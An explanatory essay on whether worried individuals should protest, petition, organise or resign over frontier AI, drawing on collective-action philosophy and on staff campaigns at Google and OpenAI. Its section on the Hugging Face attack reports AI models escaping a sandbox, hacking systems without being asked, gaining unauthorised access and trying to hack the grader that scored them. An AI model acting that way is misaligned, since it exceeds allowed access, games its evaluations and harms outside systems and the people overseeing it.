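# Whether individuals should organise, protest or petition to change frontier AI development

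## The question and the choices open to a worried person

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time, together with the work of building the next generation of it. A few companies do most of this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the West and several start-ups in China. Some people who follow it closely, including many who work in the field, believe it carries a serious chance of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a more than one in ten chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Anyone with a similar belief, whether or not they work at one of these companies, has to decide what, if anything, to do about it.

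Much of the fear concerns AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. The path from AGI to superintelligence may be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic, an AI developer, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the process was starting to happen across the industry. In November he said more precisely that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could become able to "in the near future", according to Global News'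 *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

### Who sets the pace

AI company executives decide when to train a model, how long to test it and when to release it. Their investors, their staff and governments limit what they can decide, and each gives an individual a different way to influence those decisions.

Investors supply the money and expect products in return. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eleven days later Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. He had recommended 60 to 90 days, and Global News took the gap as a sign of the pressure that investors and rivals put on safety work. He also announced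 a delay of at least six weeks to the next model, and the shares closed 15.9 per cent up that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but the delay did not visibly hurt this one. Small savers can now buy shares in the company or refuse to, though either choice has very little influence.

Staff have influence because the companies compete for the same researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice led them to choose Anthropic. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice, and customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He gives no figures and is a chief executive describing his own strategy, but a single job candidate can take this step.

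Governments can write rules that bind every company in their territory, and their competition laws limit what companies may agree among themselves. People can try to influence governments by voting, campaigning and contacting their representatives.

### What a person can do

The first five courses of action in the table are open only to people inside a company. Anyone can take the rest, employees included.

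| Course of action | What it costs | Whom it tries to move |
|---|---|---|
| Raising concerns internally | Time, and some standing if managers do not want to hear it | Managers and executives |
| Refusing certain work | A project, a promotion, possibly the job | The manager who must find somebody else |
| Organising colleagues | Many evenings, and the risk of retaliation | Executives, who cannot easily replace a large group |
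| Whistleblowing (taking evidence of wrongdoing to a regulator, legislator or journalist) | Legal danger, and often a career in the industry | Regulators, legislators and the public |
| Resigning | Salary, often shares, and a seat in the room | Executives and colleagues; the public too, if the person says why |
| Petitioning | Minutes for a signatory, months for an organiser | Governments and company leaders |
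| Lobbying | Preparation and persistence, or the money to pay a professional | Legislators and officials |
| Voting and donating | Very little for a vote; the sum itself for a donation | Candidates and parties |
| Protesting | Time, some embarrassment, occasionally arrest | Companies, the press and the public |
| Carrying on with ordinary life | Nothing at once, except whatever good the person might have done | Nobody |

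Easy actions are weak evidence of commitment. A signature takes a minute, so an executive learns little from it about how far the signatory would go. The Irish Times reported that some AI workers joked in September 2026 that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Giving up a salary is harder to dismiss, but a person can do it only once at a given company.

A worried person can have good reasons to carry on as before. They may doubt that they understand the technology well enough to demand a particular change, or they may have children to look after and no talent for politics. They may also think that a successful campaign to stop AI would do harm. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes careful builders can make it safe. In his September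 essay he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who finds this persuasive but is still afraid might reasonably take a safety job at an AI company, or leave the subject alone.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for this choice in his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it by speaking up (voice). *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short teaching summary from Tufts University, says that exit ends the leaver's complicity in what the group does and can improve the group by signalling that something is wrong. Voice is often more stressful and demanding than exit.

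Hirschman argues that the threat of exit by important members strengthens their voice, because the organisation has something to lose by ignoring them. Actual exit can weaken the voice of those who stay. Lowenstein (2025), writing on Hirschman in the *Wall Street Journal*, retells his example of a public school in decline. Affluent parents move their children to private schools. The remaining parents go to board meetings and write letters, but the school has less reason to respond because it does not depend on profit, and the families with the most influence have already left.

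As with the school, if an AI company's most worried researchers leave, those who remain may be the ones least inclined to object. But the company depends on profit and on scarce staff, so a researcher whom a rival would hire tomorrow can gain bargaining power by threatening to leave, which a parent at a public school cannot. When Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a group for concerned AI staff in September 2026, she urged people who kept their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying", The Irish Times reported.

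Some later scholars concluded from Hirschman that people have power only if they can leave easily. Schoppa disputes this in *Taking Voice Seriously*, arguing that people with limited exits are more likely to act together and speak up. His argument fits the AI case rather well. Hirschman's parents could escape a bad school by changing schools, but a researcher who resigns because AGI might kill everyone is still exposed to the danger, and moving to a rival company would only change which laboratory they helped. Resignation can end complicity, withdraw skilled labour and send a signal, but even those who leave have a reason to keep speaking up because the outcome would still affect them.

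### The attack on Hugging Face and the training pauses

This choice was fairly abstract for years, but it became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had used an unknown software flaw to break out of a sealed test environment during an evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Amodei describes a swarm of agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, attacking targets without being asked to, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He grants that the attack injured nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition might take over the internet through a network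 of hijacked machines.

Amodei runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but he did not present the incident as one company's failure. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to investigate its own models, and on 30 July it had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations.

Both companies then paused some of their training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking ability. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it checked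 the model's behaviour with smaller training runs and tests. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Mills and Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety guardrails.

Those summer pauses have largely ended. Anthropic had resumed most of the affected training by 31 August, while some high-risk environments still awaited review or better monitoring. OpenAI paused again for 11 days in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, after using its own agents to attack its defences and fixing the weaknesses they found, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.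 Outsiders can see only part of such repairs. In October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported separate flaws in OpenAI's internal systems and said they had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

One significant delay, a new one, was in effect at the end of November 2026. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Amodei stressed that no incident had forced the delay. According to Global News, the company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

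Each pause covered only one stage of training or one class of experiment, and none took a company out of the race. Amodei says explicitly that "pacing" does not mean halting technical progress. It is also hard to say how much anyone's protest contributed. The companies credit the summer pauses to the incidents and to their test results. Over the same weeks, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were meeting to discuss what to do, and many of them, along with some of Anthropic's senior leaders, had signed a letter calling for coordinated pacing. The incidents might have been enough to prompt the pauses without this pressure from employees.

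### Two views of one person's influence

One view is that people still have real influence over how AI develops, though nobody can promise a result. Amodei argues a version of this in his November essay, where he rejects the picture of AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. Individual employees do that work, and legislators who answer to voters write the laws that might oblige a company to hold a model back. Amodei is arguing for building AI carefully rather than for protest, and his own choices have far more influence than a junior engineer's. But if human decisions set the level of risk, people who can affect those decisions can try to reduce it.

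Events in September 2026 offer some support. In the week that Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over the danger, workers pressed executives for a pause, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. That Saturday, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and several members of Congress demanded investigations or regulation. The sequence is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic had already promised on 31 August to say more about coordinated pacing "in the coming weeks". The essay was therefore probably already planned when Coxon resigned, and the outcry may have changed its timing and reception more than its content.

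The other view is that competition leaves one person almost no influence. According to an essay by Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Even if an employee persuaded a whole company to stop, its rivals would catch up within months and carry on. Executives who would like to slow down together fear breaking antitrust law, and Altman's offer depended on others joining in. Meanwhile, the work is speeding up, with METR estimating in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On this view, a worried person would be pressing people who have little choice themselves, and might as well spend the time with their family.

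This argument is strong against the hope that one company will stop for good, but weaker against smaller changes. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work for between 11 days and several weeks without waiting for rivals, so they can evidently slow down a little on their own. If competition is the obstacle, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds all the competitors, which is roughly what the executives now say they want. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass people. They wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*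 (2026) summarised the case for common standards as letting developers be careful without falling behind.

A company can ask for common rules and still oppose the particular law that would impose them, so these statements are limited evidence of what it will support. They still change the disagreement, because someone who accepts everything the pessimist says about competition could think it worthwhile to press governments. A person who expects governments to fail could also value a few weeks' delay at one company. Both would need some idea of how likely one more person is to make the difference.

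## Whether one person's effort can make a difference

A campaign to slow frontier AI might need thousands of people. A worried engineer could reason that it will succeed without her if enough other people join, and fail even with her if too few do. Either way, joining would waste her time, so she may as well stay at home. Philosophers call this the no-difference argument, or the inefficacy problem, and have mostly debated it in relation to voting, pollution and eating meat.

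The argument is troubling because everyone else can reason the same way. As Fanciullo describes it in *What Is the Point of Helping*, each person acts in accordance with their own reasons, and together they bring about a morally bad outcome. The engineer's reasoning also leaves out the possibility that the others fall exactly one person short, in which case the campaign would succeed only if she joined. Much of the dispute is about how much weight that unlikely case deserves.

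### The no-difference argument

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) called it false that one altruistic choice makes no difference among very many people. He still thought the claim important, because people who believe it may stop contributing. He also saw that it affects politics in particular. A political solution benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so in a large group each person usually does better by leaving the work to others.

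Parfit's examples show how to count one person's contribution. A hundred miners are stuck in a flooding shaft, and it takes the weight of four people on a platform to lift them out. If four rescuers are already on their way, a fifth should go elsewhere and save ten other people, because the miners will get out without him. If only three others can come, a fourth should join them, even if he could save fifty people alone somewhere else. Dividing the hundred lives equally among the rescuers gives the wrong answer both times. It credits the fifth rescuer with 20 lives, more than the ten he could save elsewhere, and the fourth with 25, fewer than the fifty he could save elsewhere. The right method compares how many people live in total if he joins with how many live if he does not.

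In 1984 Parfit also thought that an act could be right or wrong because it belonged to a set of acts that together helped or harmed people. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman made the difference, but together they killed him. Parfit (1988) withdrew this idea in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, saying that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. He thought a person should instead multiply each possible good or bad effect of an act by its probability, add up the results and choose the act with the best total. On this later view, what the engineer should do depends on what she has reason to believe about everybody else.

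The best-known modern defence of inaction is Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005), which concerns climate change. He surveyed the possible moral principles and found none that obliges an individual to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. His example is driving a gas-guzzling car for fun on a sunny Sunday afternoon. The climate would be just as bad if the driver had stayed at home. According to a university teaching outline of the paper, he still allows that wasting less fuel is morally better, and that people might be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving in general.

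*Changing Society or Changing One's Behavior*, a student thesis from Leiden University, attributes to him the suggestion that the individual's duty is to promote collective action through active citizenship. If so, his view doesn't help someone who wants to avoid politics, since petitions and protests are ways of promoting collective action. But it is not obvious why his reasoning should apply to driving a car and not to political action, since one letter to a senator also seems to leave the climate unchanged.

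### A small chance of a large effect

Shelly Kagan, an American philosopher, thinks the argument confuses "probably makes no difference" with "makes no difference". In *Do I Make a Difference*, Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm. But a shopper who does not know the running total has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting the fate of 25 birds, which averages one bird per purchase, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken after every sale. The size of the crate does not matter, because with a crate of 100 the chance would be a quarter as large and the effect four times as large.

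Kagan points out that the 25th customer deserves no more credit or blame than the others. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken in one day, the butcher orders two crates, and any one of the 50 could have prevented the second by staying away. If 67 people buy one, he also orders two crates, but no single purchase made a difference, including the fiftieth. Likewise, the last person to sign in a campaign has no special status, because if the total is only just enough, every signature was necessary.

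In the simplest cases, Kagan's general rule is that if *n* people act and one act triggers a total harm *B*, each person has a 1 in *n* chance of triggering it, so the expected harm of each act is *B*/*n*. If the acts also bring a total gain *g*, each person's share of it is *g*/*n*. The expected harm of one act therefore exceeds that person's share of the gain whenever *B* exceeds *g*. The same calculation applies to benefits, so if a campaign is worth the total effort its members put in, joining it is worth one member's share of that effort.

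Kagan admits an exception. Suppose a shopper learns from reliable informants that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today, and so knows that a 67th purchase will change nothing. Kagan's objection to buying the chicken then disappears, apart from any influence the purchase has on other people. His argument therefore depends on the shopper not knowing the total.

Some would object that politics has no tipping points, because no minister can tell 40,000 letters from 40,001. Kagan answers this sort of objection by imagining a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which adds too little current for the victim to feel. The victim says he is not in pain when every switch is off and says he is when every switch is on, so at some point one more switch must change his answer. Similarly, if a minister ignores ten letters but acts on a hundred thousand, some letter must change the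 decision, though neither the minister nor the person who wrote it will ever know which one it was.

### Slack between the effort and the result

Kagan's rule fails when people know enough to see that they are far from a tipping point. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, gives the example of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. By Kagan's rule, each buyer would cause about one more T-shirt to exist. But a buyer who knows the sales record knows there is virtually no chance that exactly 18,001 people will buy one, so the expected effect of a purchase is close to zero.

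Budolfson thinks that real supply chains work much like Richard's basement. Shops throw food away, wholesalers keep stock, and the power company never notices when one household turns off its lights. It matters how reliable this slack is, not how large. One person's chance of changing the result depends on how many people are involved, but generally much more on how far the current total is from the threshold for change.

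AI companies and governments have slack as well. A company can withstand a week of bad press, and a legislator with a safe seat can ignore a large number of letters. If a government would give way only to a march of 50,000 and an organiser expects 200, then a 201st marcher, like Richard's customer, would almost certainly make no difference.

Chappell (2020) replies, in *When is inefficacy objectionable*, that the strongest reasons for one person not to bother are equally reasons for the group not to bother. If Richard sells 15,000 shirts, a thousand more buyers would change nothing, just as one more would. Similarly, a potential 201st marcher who stays home is not letting down a worthwhile joint effort, because the effort is not worthwhile at its present size. This removes some of the paradox, but it is little comfort to the organiser, who may believe that a million people would march if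 they expected one another to. The million could succeed, even though each of them has good evidence that the march will be tiny.

### Helping without being decisive

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, agrees with Budolfson that one act can have a negligible chance of changing the result, but she denies that the act is therefore useless. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2016) gives the example of a person voting for Hillary Clinton over Donald Trump. The voter sees her ballot as a small but real step towards getting Clinton elected, though she doesn't expect it to decide the winner, and Nefsky believes she is right to see it that way.

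This cannot mean that every contribution helps. Parfit's fifth rescuer adds his weight to the platform but achieves nothing. Nefsky therefore distinguishes superfluous contributions from ones that make progress. In her later paper *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), a contribution makes progress, roughly, if the outcome might still fail to come about partly because too few people act in that way. By this test, volunteering for a campaign that may yet collapse for lack of volunteers makes progress, while signing a petition that has already achieved its aim is superfluous.

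Nefsky also concludes that the duty to help is "imperfect", a term she borrows from Kant. A person must do enough over time but need not help on every possible occasion, so someone worried about AI could miss a particular protest without doing wrong. This view seems closer to how decent people think about causes than calculating each time whether to help. However, it gives little guidance on choosing between causes. Two campaigns might both need volunteers even though one is a thousand times more likely to succeed, and a person with one free evening a week needs to know which one that is.

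*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), another post by Chappell, divides Nefsky's doubts about expected value into cases with an extremely small chance of an effect and cases where the effect itself is tiny. A campaign against the risk of human extinction is the first kind of case. Its possible effect is enormous, so even a very small chance of achieving it might justify a good deal of effort.

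### A worked example

The pivotal probability is the chance that one more participant turns a collective failure into a success. Suppose that a campaign for a binding limit on frontier AI will succeed if enough people take part, and that the number needed is unknown but equally likely to be anything from 1,000 to 11,000. Suppose also that turnout will fall in that range. One more person is pivotal only if the number needed is exactly one more than the number who would have joined anyway, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

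If success would cut 0.1 percentage points from the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, it would save one-thousandth of 8 billion, or 8 million, lives in expectation. An extra person with a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing about that success would save 800 lives in expectation. That figure is an average, and in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the extra person changes nothing.

The campaign might also backfire. If there is a 40 per cent chance that success would raise the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of lowering it, the expected benefit is 60 per cent of 8 million minus 40 per cent of 8 million, or 1.6 million lives. Each extra participant would then save an expected 160 lives. The table shows how other assumptions change this estimate.

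| Turnout | Chance that success backfires | Expected lives per extra participant |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range | None | 800 |
| Within the range | 40% | 160 |
| 1 in 10 chance of being within the range, otherwise far below it | 40% | 16 |
| Within the range | 50% | 0 |
| Within the range | 60% | −160 |
| Certain to be far below 1,000 | Any | 0 |

The example's important inputs are unknown. Nobody knows how many people it would take to change a government's AI policy, or whether any number would. Nobody can measure how far a given law would reduce the risk of extinction, and experts disagree about whether some proposals would reduce it at all. Turnout is easier to estimate, at least for an organiser who has run similar events. The example also treats success as all or nothing, but a failed campaign might still win a smaller concession or train people who succeed later.

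On the same figures, joining would cut a person's own risk of death by one in ten million (0.1 percentage points multiplied by 1 in 10,000). Hardly anyone would give up a weekend for that alone, so the case for joining rests almost entirely on concern for other people. The 800 lives do not include anyone born later.

### Elections as a check

Elections can be used to test this reasoning because they have a known threshold and a public count. Suppose a million people vote by tossing fair coins. The chance of an exact tie, which one more vote would break, is about the square root of 2/(π × 1,000,000), or 0.0008. That is roughly 1 in 1,250, much higher than most people would guess.

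If the coins are slightly biased, so that each voter is known to favour one candidate with a probability of 51 per cent, the chance of a tie falls to around 1 in 10<sup>90</sup>. The expected lead is then 20,000 votes, and random variation would usually move it by only a thousand or so. Budolfson makes the same point about slack in supply chains, which he compares to elections in which voters reliably know that one candidate is ahead.

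However, voters rarely know the lean so exactly. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 55 per cent, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 100,000, and almost all of that comes from the chance that the lean is very close to 50. Kagan's 1 in *n* and Budolfson's near-zero are therefore both correct for different states of knowledge, and which one applies to a would-be campaigner depends on what she knows.

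In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?*, Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin used election forecasts to estimate the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. This would happen only if the voter's state was tied and its electoral votes were needed for a majority. The chance was about 1 in 60 million for an average voter and about 1 in 10 million in a few closely fought states. If electing the better candidate were worth $100 to each of about 300 million Americans, an average vote for that candidate would be worth an expected $500 to the country.

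Voting for somebody else's benefit can therefore be reasonable. Nye, in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable*, finds the expected-consequences reasoning convincing for votes on policies that cut a country's emissions. A campaign about AI lacks the features that make the calculation possible for elections. No polls show how close the campaign is to succeeding, and no law obliges a chief executive to give way once it has a certain number of supporters.

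### Cascades

The discussion so far has assumed that people choose independently, but in practice they watch one another. In a cascade, each person is moved to act or speak out by the number who already have. Someone who starts a cascade or keeps it going can have far more influence than if they only added one to the number taking part.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A hundred people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. One person has a threshold of 0 and will start alone, another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The first rioter sets off the person with threshold 1, those two set off the person with threshold 2, and eventually all hundred riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else stayed the same, the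 first rioter would riot alone, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others to start.

The average thresholds of the two crowds differ by only one-hundredth of a person, and a survey of their opinions would show almost no difference. Yet a journalist would probably describe one as a mob and the other as peaceful citizens watching a lone vandal. A petition at an AI company can therefore succeed without all the staff being radicals, and its failure is poor evidence that they do not care.

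Everyone in the middle of Granovetter's chain matters too. If the person with threshold 50 goes home, only 50 people riot. But his crowd is unusually fragile because it has only one person at each threshold. With two people at every threshold from 0 to 49, any one of them could refuse and the other 99 would still join. Large groups may well have this slack, in which case another early volunteer is welcome but not essential.

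In the worked example, if a person's decision to join leads three others on average to follow, it adds four participants, and the chance that they make the campaign succeed is about 4 in 10,000. Assuming no backfire, the expected number of lives saved rises from 800 to 3,200. A respected senior researcher might have this effect on her colleagues, but a stranger who signs at the end of a long list probably would not.

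In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran explains why people often fail to foresee a cascade of protest. He uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. Under East European communism, many citizens disliked the government but kept quiet, so each of them overestimated its support. Once some people protested openly in 1989, protest became safer for others, and regimes that had looked secure fell within months, surprising even leading dissidents.

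People at an AI company face less pressure than those in a police state, but an employee with valuable shares and a manager who dislikes "doomers" still has reasons to keep quiet. One public statement could show such employees that they are not alone. It could equally reveal that most of their colleagues disagree, since nobody knows beforehand how many privately agree. The burst of public statements by AI staff in September 2026 looks rather like a cascade, though a shared shock such as the attack on Hugging Face might have led many people to speak out independently.

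### The case for accepting limited influence

Someone can accept all of Kagan's arithmetic and still decide to stay out of AI politics, most obviously because of competition. The figure of 800 lives depends on success binding the industry. If a campaign changes only one company, rivals may soon cancel out most of the benefit, and a company may simply replace an employee who resigns. If the reduction in risk were a hundred times smaller, the 800 lives would become 8. Including a 40 per cent chance of backfiring and a 1 in 10 chance that turnout is close to sufficient would reduce the 8 to 0.16.

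There is a serious risk that a campaign will backfire. It may work best on the most careful company, whose staff and managers are most willing to listen, and so give the lead to a more reckless one. Amodei similarly fears that authoritarian states would overtake democracies that paused. Protesters can also annoy people who would otherwise have supported them. None of this is certain, but anyone who joins is responsible for the chance of harm as well as the chance of good.

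It may also be impossible to estimate these chances. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a page of the online textbook Utilitarianism.net, uses James Lenman's distinction between an act's visible effects and the invisible ones that nobody can know. The usual reply is that a person has no reason to expect the invisible effects to be good rather than bad, so she can act on the visible ones. On this view, if saving a life looks good based on its visible effects, it is good in expectation.

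Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts this reply only for some cases. In *Cluelessness* (2016) she considers someone who helps a stranger across the road. This might delay a driver and change which child he later conceives, but it is as likely to prevent a tyrant as to produce one, so the helper can ignore the possibility. Other choices involve what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where there are definite reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Her examples include giving to a charity that saves lives, because a larger population might be good or bad for the world, and economists have studied the question without settling it.

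A pause in AI development seems to be one of the hard cases. It would give safety researchers more time, but it might also let less careful developers catch up, or let computing power build up and make later progress more sudden. In the worked example, the result ranges from 480 lives saved if the chance of backfiring is 20 per cent to 160 lives lost if it is 60 per cent. Someone who cannot tell which is closer to the truth could use the midpoint to get a definite number, but this would not reduce her uncertainty.

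The personal sacrifices of activism also weigh against it, and they are nearly certain, unlike the benefits. A person may lose friends, sleep, money or a job she was good at. She will almost never see whom she may have saved, because no one can identify the people who would have died in a catastrophe that did not happen. After five years of failed campaigns, she will not be able to tell whether she was unlucky or the work was hopeless from the start.

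She could instead spend her evenings earning money to give away. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that its top-rated charities save a life for several thousand dollars, so a well-paid engineer can save several people a year this way. The evidence for this is far better than for any AI campaign. Several lives is far fewer than the 800 expected lives, but far more than 0.16. Like Parfit's fifth rescuer, she may do the most good by leaving a task that already has enough people and helping elsewhere.

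The Stoics offer a way to live with this. Epictetus, a former slave who taught philosophy in the Roman Empire, began his *Handbook* by separating what is up to us from what is not. He put our judgements, desires and choices in the first group and our bodies, property, reputation and position in the second, and he warned that people who stake their happiness on the second group will be miserable. The future of AI belongs in the second group because no individual controls it, and a person who accepts this can stop treating every news story as a personal failure.

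Accepting limited influence is compatible with a good deal of effort, because it is a view about what to expect and how to feel about it. Marcus Aurelius, who admired the Stoic Epictetus, governed an empire. In *On Ends*, Cicero has a Stoic speaker compare someone living well to an archer who does everything he can to aim well, although hitting the target is not the good he ultimately seeks. A Stoic might well campaign against dangerous AI without being distressed if the campaign failed.

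### Fatalism and the idle argument

Fatalism, the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does, is a much stronger claim than that one person has little influence. Someone can think her own part is small and still believe that the outcome depends on what people do. In discussions of AI, fatalists often say that superintelligence is inevitable, so there is no point in trying to stop it or make it safer.

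Ancient philosophers called this the "idle argument", because anyone who followed it would do nothing. Cicero records it in *On Fate*, using the example of an illness. According to the argument, fate has already settled whether you will recover, and calling a doctor cannot change that, so there is no point in calling one.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the idle argument. He said that some events are fated only together with others. If Laius is fated to have a son called Oedipus, it does not follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Likewise, the patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor, so the argument's premise that he will recover whether or not he calls one is false.

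The reply works equally well for someone who believes a forecast rather than fate. A forecast of AI catastrophe includes a guess about how companies, governments and campaigners will behave. If a forecaster reports a low risk because she expects a treaty, that low risk depends on somebody negotiating the treaty, so the negotiators cannot use her estimate as a reason to stop.

Chrysippus's argument leaves open whether calling the doctor will help a particular patient. A doctor makes no difference to whether someone recovers from a cold or dies of an untreatable disease. Knowing whether a doctor would help requires evidence about the illness and the treatment. A person deciding whether to sign a petition, march or resign likewise needs evidence about what such actions have achieved.

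## Staff campaigns inside Google and OpenAI

Employees of AI companies can put pressure on their employers in a way outsiders can't, by refusing to do the work. Since 2018, staff at Google and OpenAI have campaigned over a military contract, the dismissal of a chief executive, a political donation and sales to the US government. The results range from complete success to almost no visible effect, and the most successful campaign was not about safety.

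### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, used machine learning to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. When staff learned of this early in 2018, they wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 had signed the letter by early April and about 4,000 by mid-May, roughly one in twenty employees.

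Managers replied at first that the software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. They also told staff that the contract was worth just $9 million, though leaked emails later suggested that executives expected it to bring in much more. About a dozen employees resigned, and nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed for classified military work.

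On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. People who heard her told reporters that she called the backlash terrible for the company. Executives seldom admit so plainly that a protest influenced them, so Maven is one of the better pieces of evidence that staff can change a company's decisions.

Six days later Pichai published AI principles. Google promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms, but kept the right to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

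The drone programme carried on with other contractors, including Palantir, and the Pentagon still got its software. The staff had changed who did the work and perhaps slowed it a little. The weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months, until Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and co-wrote the announcement, later said the world had become more dangerous and the company needed to work with governments. In place of the bans, he described a test of whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

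Staff could not enforce the 2018 promise because Google could change it on its own. They were probably also in a weaker position to object by 2025, after the company laid off 12,000 people in 2023. But the revolt was still affecting Google in March 2026, when the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

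The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest, and then resign. The signatories wrote that they might otherwise leave for a new Microsoft unit that the two men were going to run. The letter had about 500 names when reporters first saw it and soon had more than 700, out of roughly 770 employees. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

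A threat to resign together is usually weak, because each employee has to wonder whether the others will leave and what will happen to her if they don't. At OpenAI, other employers removed most of that risk. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) describes how Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Marc Benioff, the founder of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who sent him a CV.

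Staying had also become risky. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and nobody would pay that for a company without its leaders or most of its researchers. Valuable shares normally give employees a reason to keep quiet and stay in their jobs, but here they gave even those indifferent to Altman a reason to sign.

Business Insider reported some weeks later that few employees had wanted to work at Microsoft and that some had felt pressured to sign. But the directors never found out how many would have left. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had sided with the board against Altman but then signed the letter. Hetzner concludes that OpenAI could not withstand the exodus and that the threat of it ended the revolt against Altman. Microsoft and other investors were pushing for the same outcome, but much of their influence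 came from the prospect of staff leaving.

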